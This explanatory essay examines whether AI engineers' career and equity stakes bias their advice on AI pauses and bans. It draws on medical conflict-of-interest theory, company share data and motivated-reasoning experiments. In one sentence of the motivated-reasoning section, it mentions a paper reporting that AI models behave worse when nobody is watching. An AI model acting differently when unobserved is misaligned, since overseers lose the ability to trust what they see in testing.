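# Are machine-learning engineers biased when they advise on AI regulation or bans?

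## What is a conflict of interest, and does the wish to keep working count as one?

Machine-learning engineers design, train and test AI systems. Governments that are thinking of regulating those systems ask the engineers for advice, because few other people know what the systems can do or how fast they are improving. But a law that halted the training of the most capable models would end the engineers' current projects, and could also reduce their income and standing. Medical researchers have argued for more than three decades about whether stakes like these distort expert advice, mostly with money in mind. In AI, much of the suspicion is instead about the engineers' wish to keep doing their work.

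Some critics inside the AI safety community (the researchers and advocates who try to keep AI from causing serious harm) say that many safety researchers come from machine learning, like doing it, and tend to decide that the best way to make AI safe is to do more machine-learning research. A pause in AI development would stop that research. So when such a researcher opposes a pause, the critics wonder how much of the opposition comes from principle and how much from not wanting to change jobs. The accusation doesn't depend on money, so it applies to a modestly paid academic as well as to a millionaire.

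Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models (mechanistic interpretability), responded to the charge by writing that many of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies entered the field because arguments about AI risk had convinced them. He said they openly worry that their team's strategy does too little about that risk, and some will let others take the credit for work they think reduces it. If they had only wanted enjoyable machine-learning work, he wrote, they could have found it in plenty of other places. He conceded that the conflicts of interest look real, and he thought it was more reasonable to be sceptical of senior leaders' motives, because their incentives are messier.

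Nanda's testimony has some value because he knows these people and most of their accusers don't, even though he is one of them. But it is mainly about why people joined. The critics also worry that people's judgment may suffer after some years in a job they love, which can happen to sincere people without their knowing it.

### The standard definitions

The definition most used in medicine comes from a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine. It describes a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates "a risk that professional ..." on a primary interest "will be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, and the Institute's examples are the integrity of research, the welfare of patients and the quality of medical education. Secondary interests include career motives as well as financial gain. The report,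 as quoted in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, lists the desire for professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues.

The Institute took the idea from Dennis Thompson, whose wording was a little stronger. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden*, a study of pharmacists who work for retail chains, quotes him as describing conditions in which judgment "tends to be unduly influenced", whereas the Institute wrote only of a risk. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) point out in *Understanding “interests”* that Thompson did not think secondary interests illegitimate. A doctor may want to earn a living, and an engineer may want interesting problems. The problem arises when that want weighs more than it should in a judgment they owe to somebody else.

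In a 2001 book on conflicts of interest in the professions, Michael Davis and Andrew Stark say that a person has a conflict if she is in a relationship that requires her to exercise judgment on another's behalf and has a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. They count as an interest any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion that makes her judgment less reliable than it would normally be. Because this includes emotions, love of one's work can qualify as easily as a shareholding.

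The relationship is the harder condition to meet. An engineer who complains over dinner about a proposed pause in AI development has an interest but no conflict, because she owes nobody impartial judgment. When she testifies to a legislature or sits on a government panel, she does have a conflict, because her listeners rely on her to judge for them. Signing an open letter as an expert falls somewhere in between, though her signature would carry little weight if readers did not rely on her expertise.

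It can also be unclear whose interest comes first. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth retell a case from the Australian ethicist Christopher Mayes, in which a fertility company's code of conduct stated that its doctors' "primary responsibility is to the Company and its Shareholders". Mayes argued that if commerce kept eroding doctors' duties in this way, nobody could say which interest was primary, and the notion of a conflict of interest would stop making sense. AI engineers are in a worse position than those doctors because they generally have an employment contract but no oath to fall back on. When engineers advise the public, it is sensible to treat the public's interest in a sound decision as primary and the employer's success as secondary, but an engineer who has never had to think about it may not rank them that way.

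Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, applied the Davis and Stark definition to AI research itself. They treated any author's affiliation with a company as a conflict by definition, and examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author had a company affiliation on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They stress that a person with a conflict need not act on it, so the figure measures exposure to conflicts, not how much distortion followed. The count also covers only company affiliations, so it treats a university researcher who has never taken a company's money as free of conflict, even if their whole career depends on training large models.

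### Conflicted, biased, insincere or wrong

People who say that an engineer has a conflict of interest often mean that she is biased, insincere or wrong, but these are separate charges. Suppose she tells a parliamentary committee that a pause would be a mistake. If a pause would end her work, she has a conflict of interest, and she would have it even if she had recommended the pause. She is biased if that stake systematically tilts how she weighs the evidence, whether or not she is aware of it. She is insincere if she does not believe what she told the committee, and wrong if a pause would do more good than harm.

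An adviser can have a conflict of interest, be insincere, be biased or be wrong, in any combination. A biased adviser can be right by luck, and one with no stake can be sincere, impartial and still badly mistaken. Each claim needs its own evidence. Comparing her job with the text of the proposal is enough to show a conflict. A gap between what she says in public and in private would be evidence of insincerity. Bias is the hardest to establish for any one person, because nobody can observe what she would have concluded without the stake, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups who know about as much and have different amounts to lose. Whether she is wrong depends on the arguments about pauses, not on her employment record.

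A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully than usual, but it does not show that the argument is false. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo took a position on the AI pause debate while he worked at OpenAI, and marked the views as his own. He credited the safety movement's focus on technical alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) with keeping the movement on a better path, and he did not think it "epistemically reasonable" to regard technical progress on the problem as hopeless. A long pause could have cost OpenAI a great deal of money, but whether that progress is hopeless does not depend on who employs him.

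Part of the confusion is about blame. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth note that lawyers treat a conflict of interest as a structural fact about a case, to be managed without shame, while doctors tend to take the suggestion that they have one as an accusation against their character. Participants in the AI debate have reacted as the doctors do. Nanda's reply is largely a defence of his colleagues' characters. It succeeds fairly well as one, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that good people with a stake in frontier work may favour certain conclusions.

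### What a restriction would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A restriction is any binding limit on that work. Some restrictions only require companies to disclose information about their models, and others require companies to get a licence before training or releasing one. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of development, and a ban is a prohibition with no set end.

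In 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban companies from building "superintelligent" programs, meaning ones that could surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down. The sponsors had not yet introduced the bill in Congress when Common Dreams reported on it that September. Data for Progress had polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the plan, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it.

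An engineer's stake depends a good deal on which restriction is under discussion. A duty to disclose test results does not change her job. If she trains frontier models, the Sanders-Casar bill would suspend her job and permanently outlaw part of what she hoped to do next. Safety researchers would lose work at the frontier for as long as the halt lasted, but depending on how the law defined "advanced", a lot of work on smaller or narrower systems would remain lawful. The critics therefore overstate the loss when they suggest that these researchers could no longer do machine learning at all.

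### The dispute over non-financial interests

People in medicine have argued for years about whether this kind of stake counts as a conflict of interest. In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a case about a lifelong smoker. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the experts on the other side had testified without pay. The judge considered the unpaid experts more biased because they had spent their careers on the research they were testifying about.

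Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, begin with that ruling and argue against the thinking behind it. Everyone who does research has beliefs, training, rivals and ambitions, which Bero and Grundy call interests. They define a conflict of interest more narrowly and offer three rules of thumb for recognising one. First, a conflict can, at least theoretically, be eliminated. An investigator can sell her shares in a company, but she cannot get rid of her training. Second, a conflict pushes in a consistent direction within a given set of circumstances, as industry sponsorship pushes results towards the sponsor's product. Third, its influence can reach far beyond one person, as when tobacco money distorted a whole body of research on second-hand smoke. They class career advancement and the desire for fame as interests, not conflicts.

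Bero and Grundy think it does harm to treat non-financial interests as conflicts of interest. At the time of their paper, 57% of the US National Library of Medicine's core clinical journals asked authors to disclose some non-financial conflict. Bero and Grundy thought these long lists of interests drew attention away from money, where the evidence of bias is strongest. They also thought that if everything counts as a conflict, people start to believe that nothing can be done about conflicts. In their most telling example, US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees had removed some experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". According to an analysis they cite, each removal led to a decision that favoured industry, and no committee had ever excluded an expert for supporting a drug, so a seemingly neutral rule had in practice excluded only doubters.

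Marc Rodwin, a professor of health law, reaches a similar view through legal history. The concept began in fiduciary law, which governs trustees and others who must act for someone else, and he says that the law today regulates only financial conflicts. People can avoid those fairly easily, which is less true of convictions and career ambitions. In a published debate with him, Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues argued that ideological commitments influence medical research and practice, and that people should disclose and manage them. Rodwin replied that many such interests are simply part of life.

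Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017) make the fullest case for the other side in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. They find no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts, and few practical differences. In their 2025 paper, Wiersma and colleagues add that reputation and status may motivate people more than money does, and that these rewards often come with money. (A promotion, for example, brings both.) They had earlier reviewed health journal articles on the subject and found writers worried about beliefs, careers, prestige, and the desire to get along with or impress other people. They admit that researchers have studied the effects of non-financial conflicts much less than those of money, and *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (2025) also reports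 that such conflicts have received comparatively little attention. This limited research is compatible with either small or large effects.

Although theorists disagree about what counts as a conflict of interest, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service in England, has used a category called "personal non-pecuniary interest". According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) Clinical Guidelines Programme*, it covers an expert who has reached a clear opinion on a treatment through her own research, or has stated one publicly in a way others could reasonably see as prejudicial. It also covers anyone who holds office in a professional or advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter. Writers on guidelines usually call the first two cases intellectual conflicts, because the expert has a position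 to defend.

Applied to AI, this definition would catch an academic who had signed a letter calling for a pause, an engineer who had signed a letter opposing one, and the director of a campaign group. It would not catch an engineer who loved her job but had kept quiet, unless her salary put her under NICE's separate heading for payments from the industry concerned. That is uncomfortably close to what happened on the American drug committees, where people with a visible opinion left while others with a less visible stake stayed.

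The World Association of Medical Editors describes a situation closer to the engineer's. Its policy, explained in *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, covers "intellectual passion", the tendency to favour positions one has already taken. The association also warns that doctors who earn their living by reading mammograms or performing colonoscopies may be biased in favour of those procedures. Such a doctor may be biased even if no company pays her, because a finding against the procedure would make her skill worth less. An engineer who trains frontier models has built her career on a skill in much the same way. The editors class the mammogram case as a financial conflict because the doctor's income is at stake, which supports the point that money and work are hard to separate.

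Bero and Grundy have the stronger argument about evidence, and the drug committees are a reason for caution about excluding experts for their opinions. Their conceptual claim is less secure. They accept that some conflicts of interest have nothing to do with money, such as those between spouses who work in the same laboratory, so their distinction is not between financial and non-financial interests. They leave out ambition because it has no predictable direction, arguing that climate scientists and people who deny climate change have become equally famous. That is fair about ambition in general, but it fits badly when the interest is a particular job and the decision is whether to abolish it.

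### Testing the wish to keep working

Consider, then, how the wish to go on building frontier systems fares against the criteria that each side uses.

An engineer's interest in continuing to work is easier to identify than it sounds, because anyone with a job description and the text of a bill can work out whether the bill would stop that person's current work. Whether the engineer would mind is harder to tell, since enjoyment is private and some engineers may be tired of the AI race and glad of a halt. Financial disclosure has a similar limit, since a form records how many shares somebody owns but not how much she cares about being rich. Paul Komesaroff, who has written with Wiersma's co-authors, puts pertinence first among his criteria for a non-financial interest, and it is hard to think of an interest more pertinent to a decision than a job the decision would end.

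The wish to keep working can bias someone for or against regulation, depending on the proposal. It gives a safety researcher who works on frontier models a reason to oppose a pause or ban on that work. The same researcher might gain from a law requiring companies to test their models before release, because somebody would have to do the testing. This variation does not count against calling the wish a conflict of interest, because Bero and Grundy require only that the direction of the bias be consistent within a set of circumstances, and for a given proposal it usually is.

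Nanda's reply helps show whether a person could give the interest up, but it can support either side. If enjoyable machine-learning work is easy to find elsewhere, these researchers would lose less from a pause than the critics suppose, and the pull on their judgment should be weaker. But an engineer could then also leave the frontier, so the interest is one she could eliminate, and it passes the test that Bero and Grundy put first. If nothing else compares with frontier work, leaving is much harder and the pull is correspondingly strong. Leaving would certainly be a bigger sacrifice than selling shares, so Rodwin would probably say that no rule could sensibly demand it. Bero and Grundy cannot say quite the same, because they count close personal relationships as a source of conflict while admitting that ending the relationship is in most cases an extreme measure.

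Rodwin's own terms may also cover the wish to keep working. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, which compares positions in this dispute, reports that he would describe conflicts in terms of either incentives or conflicting loyalties, and it explains incentives as "financial or other benefits". Keeping work that one loves looks like an "other benefit". He would probably still resist counting it, because the law has no practical way to take the benefit away.

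Separating the interest from expertise is the most difficult part. Nobody can know how frontier models behave without spending time with them, and most people who spent that time did so because they liked it. But an engineer who has retired, or moved to medical imaging, keeps most of what she knew and has little to lose from a pause. If there were no such people, the wish to keep working would be part of being an expert, like disciplinary training, and calling it a conflict would amount to disqualifying experts for being experts. Knowledge in this field goes out of date within months, though, so experts without the interest tend to know somewhat less about the newest systems. How much less is an empirical matter and probably varies with the question. Someone who left two years ago may be a poor judge of what the latest model can do but a good judge of whether companies keep their promises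 about testing.

Bero and Grundy think a personal interest has influence only within one person's sphere, while sponsorship amplifies the sponsor's influence. That is right for a single scientist's private enthusiasm, but engineers at frontier companies share the same stake in the same decision. If that stake biases their judgment at all, it should bias most of them in the same direction, so consulting more of them would not average out the error. Their employers also have commercial reasons to oppose a halt and are well placed to amplify the advice that suits them. No one has measured any of this for AI engineers. It is an inference from the incentives involved, and it assumes that the bias exists.

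On these criteria, the wish to keep working at the frontier counts as a conflict of interest when someone advises on a pause or a ban. It easily meets the Institute of Medicine's definition, and it fits Bero and Grundy's rules better than the place of career advancement on their list would suggest. Their fear that the label will spread until it covers everybody can be partly answered, because the extent of a person's conflict depends on the question. A theorist who enjoys mathematics and has reached the convenient conclusion that mathematics is what will make AI safe has an interest, and perhaps a bias about which research deserves funding. But he can go on proving theorems during a pause, so he has much less of a conflict on that question than an engineer whose training runs would stop.

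## What do AI engineers stand to lose or gain from restrictions?

If frontier training were halted, an engineer could lose a lot of money and her current projects, and she might wait longer for the benefits she expects from advanced AI. A colleague who builds products on existing models might lose much less. Money is the easiest of these losses to measure, especially since November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public.

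### Pay and equity

Engineers at frontier companies usually receive a salary and equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. The equity vests, or becomes theirs, over several years in the job. Engineers who leave early normally forfeit whatever has not vested.

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of equity at the offering price of $83 a share, an average of roughly $44 million for each of its approximately 5,300 workers. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million and that 96% of the staff held more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimated far fewer millionaires, about 2,800 even with former employees included, partly because it looked only at vested equity. Both firms relied on models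 because Anthropic's filing does not give individual holdings. Salaries are small by comparison. In 2024 the company advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, plus equity.

Employees must stay at the company to receive much of this wealth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, vest over four years of service. The units also depended on the public offering going ahead, so until November a law that delayed the listing could have kept staff waiting for those shares. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff have been there for less than two years and probably have more than half of their first grants still to earn. Early employees are better protected, because $73 billion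 of the $119 billion in paper gains on options had already vested as of September.

Even vested shares are hard to sell quickly. Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after that, most of them must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. The rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but they also keep employees exposed to regulation for longer. If Congress suddenly moved towards a pause, an engineer who had not already scheduled a sale could not sell before the price fell.

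Some employees sold shares earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic completed an offer to buy about $4.66 billion of shares from selected holders, including current and former staff, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anthropic paid just under $26 a share, less than a third of what the public paid in November. Employees who sold in April have less at stake now.

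Others have promised to give much of their equity away. Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to donate 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees get special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged her shares won't get rich from them, but she may still worry about how much money a pause would cost the charities.

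OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its staff mostly depend on company-organised sales to turn theirs into cash. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) puts these sales at $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the latest round, in August 2026. More than 600 current and former employees sold shares in the 2025 round, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, expects the listing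 in 2027. A pause in AI development before then could delay both the listing and any further staff sale.

There is less evidence about pay at Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta has tried to lure researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories with nine-figure packages, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, but those offers are a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer earns. Google and Meta also make a great deal of money from advertising, so a pause in frontier training should do less damage to a million dollars of their stock than to a million dollars of Anthropic stock.

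In a filing quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident anywhere in the industry could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". In thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. If that is right, a ban on superintelligence would remove much of what shareholders are paying for.

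Being rich can also make people more independent. An engineer with $40 million does not need the next million, so she can risk giving advice that her employer dislikes. Losing the work itself may well matter more to her than losing the money.

### Skills, colleagues and standing

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of text and other data. An engineer who can keep a pretraining run going across thousands of chips can use that skill in very few places. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, and no university can offer anything comparable. If a law stopped large training runs everywhere, she could not take the skill to a competitor. She would still be a good programmer, but she could not use the rarest part of her expertise.

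It may not stay valuable for long anyway. Anthropic reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures come from a document meant to attract investors, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Still, an engineer who believes that AI will soon do most of her job has reason to resent losing one of her few remaining years in it. But a ban on automating AI research might keep human engineers employed for longer, so on this point her career interest could favour a strict law.

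Engineers can also gain or lose status through what they say about regulation, whether or not any law passes. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the AI scene in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a strong interest in AI risk, that "doomer" has become a low-status label among investors and start-up founders there. She thinks this is less true inside the AI companies, where plenty of people worry about catastrophe. An engineer at one of these companies who publicly supports a pause may therefore lose little respect among her colleagues but quite a lot among investors who might fund her next company.

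Younger researchers now want to work at the AI companies. A friend of Sun's who is doing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at these companies, and that some had chosen dissertation topics to suit them. This is one person's account of one department, but it shows how researchers can develop a career interest in the companies before they work there. Students who have shaped their research around frontier companies would lose from a pause even though they don't yet own shares.

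Academics depend more on publication than company engineers do. They can study a released model for years, but journals and conferences reward work on new ones, so a halt could make their subject less fashionable. Company engineers often cannot publish their best methods, and their reputations probably depend more on having worked on a famous model. They would lose that credit if the model were cancelled. A long pause might also break up a team that had taken years to assemble. Nobody seems to have measured how much engineers would mind this, or how much they would miss working on the technical problems.

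### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

In the same interview, which Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, Sun said she had spent about an hour each with researchers at frontier companies, asking how they think AI will affect the world. Some were friends and some were strangers, and the conversations were off the record.

Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old with B grades. Most had no idea, and they doubted that many jobs would be left for such a person. Sun added that it was not unusual for researchers at their companies to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%. She said she would probably not build a technology she thought that dangerous, so she asked them why they did.

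The more common answer was that the benefits would be worth it. These researchers hope that AI will end disease and let people live indefinitely, and that it will make goods so cheap that nobody has to work. Someone who believes this has a personal reason to want AI soon, because if it is delayed by a few years, she or her parents could die before the cures arrive.

This hope is an odd private interest, since everyone else would get the cures too. It becomes a problem when the researcher accepts a risk on behalf of people who would not accept it themselves. Sun pointed out that many people do not want to live forever. She also said that a universal basic income, which many San Francisco researchers look forward to, is very unpopular with Americans, who mostly want jobs. Engineers who advise a government may overestimate how much the public would give up to get this future quickly.

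Many researchers also told her that somebody was going to build superintelligence whatever they did, and that they could at least help to make it safer. This gives them some reason to take the job but much less reason to oppose a binding restriction, because a restriction that applied to every company would stop their rivals too. Engineers who continue only because others would carry on without them should welcome such a law if they think governments could enforce it, though they might doubt that, particularly abroad. If they would still object to a law that they expected to work, they must have another reason for continuing.

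The wish to own a part of the future worried Sun more. Some young workers fear joining a "permanent underclass" of people who own no share in AI and have no bargaining power once machines do the work. Sun says the phrase is partly an edgy joke and most people who use it don't believe it literally, but she knows people who took jobs at AI companies because of the fear behind it. For them, equity is a kind of insurance. A pause would make that equity less valuable, but it would also postpone the disaster they are insuring against, so even this very self-interested motive is not a clear reason to oppose a pause.

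A smaller group cared little whether humans stayed in charge. One influential person told Sun that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. She does not think this view is common inside the companies.

The admissions about money are fairly credible because no employer was listening and people do not usually invent unflattering motives for themselves. But Sun did not say how many researchers gave each reason, and some of the researchers were her friends. She was also asking why they build AI, not what they would tell a legislator about a pause.

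### How the stakes differ between jobs

A restriction's effect on workers depends on their jobs as well as the law. The table shows the likely effects of four restrictions on four kinds of worker. These are inferences from what each job involves, since nobody has measured the effects. The first three rows assume the worker is at a large company. The pause covers only training models more capable than today's.

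| | Disclosure duties | Licensing with audits | One-year pause | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining engineer** | Some extra paperwork | Slower projects, but perhaps fewer competitors | Main work stops for a year and equity loses value | Frontier work ends and equity may lose much of its value |
| **Applied engineer** | Almost no change | New models arrive later | Job continues on existing models, but equity loses value | Job probably continues, with less growth to hope for |
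| **Laboratory safety researcher** | More demand for testing | More demand for testing, and new jobs with auditors | More time to study existing models, but no new ones | Work on the most capable systems ends, while work on permitted models continues |
| **Academic** | Better information about company models | Work as an auditor, but possibly a licence for large experiments | A chance to catch up with the companies | Little immediate loss, though some research may become illegal |

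Whether an engineer gains or loses from licensing can depend on her employer. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and could easily pay for audits, while a start-up with twenty employees might have to stop training large models. A pretraining engineer at the large company may therefore be safer in her job with a licensing law than without one, but her counterpart at the start-up has good reason to oppose it. Under a ban on superintelligence, both would eventually have no frontier models they were allowed to train.

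So the engineer at the large company could support licences and oppose a ban, and both positions would serve her interests. Her support for "regulation" in general is poor evidence that she has set those interests aside, because she may support only the kind that would do her little harm.

A restriction can also improve an engineer's job prospects while reducing the value of her equity. During a pause, companies might try to earn more from the models they already had, so an applied engineer could be in more demand even as her shares lost value. A pause could also give a safety researcher the time she has always said her field needs, but it would hurt the prospects of the company that pays her salary.

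How much engineers would lose from a pause also depends on whether it covers every company. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to its rivals, and its employees' shares would lose value. If every company had to stop at once, none would fall behind, and the loss to each should be smaller. According to thezvi, Anthropic argues in its filing that slowing down is useful only if the whole industry does it. That is a reasonable argument about safety, and an industry-wide slowdown would also cost Anthropic's employees less than if the company slowed down alone.

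### What a pause might cost one engineer

Suppose an engineer holds $4 million of unvested shares and a one-year pause would lower their expected value by 25%. She would lose $1 million on paper. If there is also a one-in-five chance that her employer would lay her off at the start of the pause, before any of the shares vested, their expected value to her falls to 80% of $3 million, or $2.4 million. Her expected loss is then $1.6 million, or 40% of the shares' original value.

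She would lose the $1.6 million only if the pause happened, and one engineer's advice rarely decides that. If her testimony in favour made a pause one percentage point more likely, it would cost her $16,000 on average. That is not much for someone with millions in shares, and it gives her little reason to lie to a legislature. Her feelings about the pause may depend more on the full $1.6 million, because she has to imagine the pause happening when she weighs the arguments.

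She could also earn a living in other ways, since companies compete hard for people with her skills. But the largest offers come from companies racing to train better models, and a pause would give those companies much less reason to make them. Her next job would probably still pay well compared with most jobs, but less than her old one.

The more serious reason for engineers to support restrictions is that a catastrophe would kill them and their families along with everyone else. Suppose the pause in this example lowered the engineer's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. If she considered only her shares and her own survival, she would favor the pause if she valued her life at more than $160 million. If the pause lowered the risk by ten percentage points, the threshold would be $16 million.

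Most people care about their children and strangers as well as themselves, which strengthens the case for a pause from an engineer's point of view. How much it does so depends entirely on how much she thinks a pause would reduce the danger. If she thinks the danger is negligible, her concern for others gives her no reason to support a pause, and she has a financial reason to hope the danger is negligible.

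## How can an interest change the view of a sincere person?

An engineer may hope that AI is safe, but she can't simply decide to believe it. Psychologists have closely studied one way her interests could still affect what she sincerely believes. In motivated reasoning, people test a welcome conclusion less severely than an unwelcome one, usually without noticing. An AI company's staff could also lean against a pause because people who favour one don't apply or don't stay (selection), or because new employees gradually take on their colleagues' views (socialisation).

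The difference between these explanations matters to anyone listening to her advice. If selection explains her view, the job has not altered her judgment and she would think the same in an unrelated profession, whereas if motivated reasoning explains it, she would see the matter differently if she had nothing to lose.

### Motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account, distinguishes the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find one. But they search their memories mainly for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and they don't realise they would have remembered other facts if they had wanted a different one.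 For example, a student who wants to do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures.

An engineer who doesn't want to stop work might remember the time her team found a dangerous behaviour in a model and fixed it before release. She may also know of problems that nobody fixed. If she doesn't think of those, her conclusion can be lopsided even if everything she tells a committee is true.

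The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the same habit this way: people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. A little supporting evidence is enough for them to accept the first kind, and almost any flaw lets them reject the second. Suppose the engineer reads one paper reporting that a safety technique works and another reporting that models behave worse when nobody is watching. If she checks the sample size only in the second paper, the check is reasonable, but she should have made it in both.

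Evidence limits how far an interest can change a person's view. In Kunda's words, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong. An engineer can't easily persuade herself that a model passed a test it failed. Evidence constrains her much less on whether a pause would make a catastrophe less likely, because the answer depends on forecasts about technical progress and foreign governments. Unfortunately, legislators most want her opinion on this kind of question.

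Careful thinking does not reliably protect people either. The legal scholar Dan Kahan explains in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that people's goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. He adds that some researchers have found that expert scientists' goals at least sometimes steer how they evaluate evidence.

Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias, but it doesn't always. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of the experiments, this worked only if people were told they would have to justify their judgments before they saw the evidence. But these participants had no reason to prefer one answer, and an engineer advising on an AI pause usually has one.

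Psychologists have long disagreed about whether motives are needed to explain such results. In the 1970s, critics argued that people might draw self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. An engineer who has spent years watching models become more useful without causing a disaster has some grounds for optimism, regardless of her salary. To separate the effect of an interest from that of earlier beliefs, researchers have to assign the interest at random.

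### The motorcycle case

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome leaned towards their own side, and that pairs with larger biases had longer strikes. But this didn't show that bias prolonged the strikes, because people with larger biases might simply have been more stubborn. To address this problem, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues used a lawsuit in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) and varied when people learned which side they were on.

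*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the experiment. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both participants in a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had read them too. They wrote down what settlement a neutral person would consider fair, and guessed how much a Texas judge who had read the same material had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. The judge had awarded $30,560.

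The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, with $1 of real money for every $10,000 in the case. They submitted bids every five minutes, and each failure to agree cost both of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Some participants learned their side before they read the testimony, while others learned it after they had read the testimony and made their guesses, just before they negotiated.

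When participants knew their side from the start, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by about $18,500 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their side only after guessing, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The smaller gap can only be chance, because nobody in that group had a side when they guessed.

The researchers assigned the sides at random and the participants had no colleagues, so neither selection nor socialisation can explain the difference. The participants had only a few dollars at stake in the case, and would earn a small reward for guessing accurately. Even if the role only drew their attention to certain facts, without making them want anything, it still changed their judgment.

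Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also reviewed a field study of which other districts teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania considered comparable to their own. People who argue about AI choose comparisons too. An engineer who compares AI with electricity will probably think worse of a pause than one who compares it with nuclear weapons, and neither comparison is plainly wrong.

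The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, and the self-serving weight that participants gave to legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and one statistical test of the replication gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. The researchers called the replication successful, which is fair for the direction of the effect but somewhat overstates the evidence for its size.

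### People who advise for a client

The motorcyclist and the driver were arguing for themselves, whereas an engineer who gives advice is more like an auditor, whom a company pays to judge its accounts on behalf of investors. Don Moore, Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that honest auditors can be unintentionally biased towards their clients. In experiments published in 2010, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman compared what people said publicly on behalf of an interested party with their private judgments, for which they had a clear incentive to be objective. The private judgments leaned the same way as the public ones, so the participants seem to have believed what they said.

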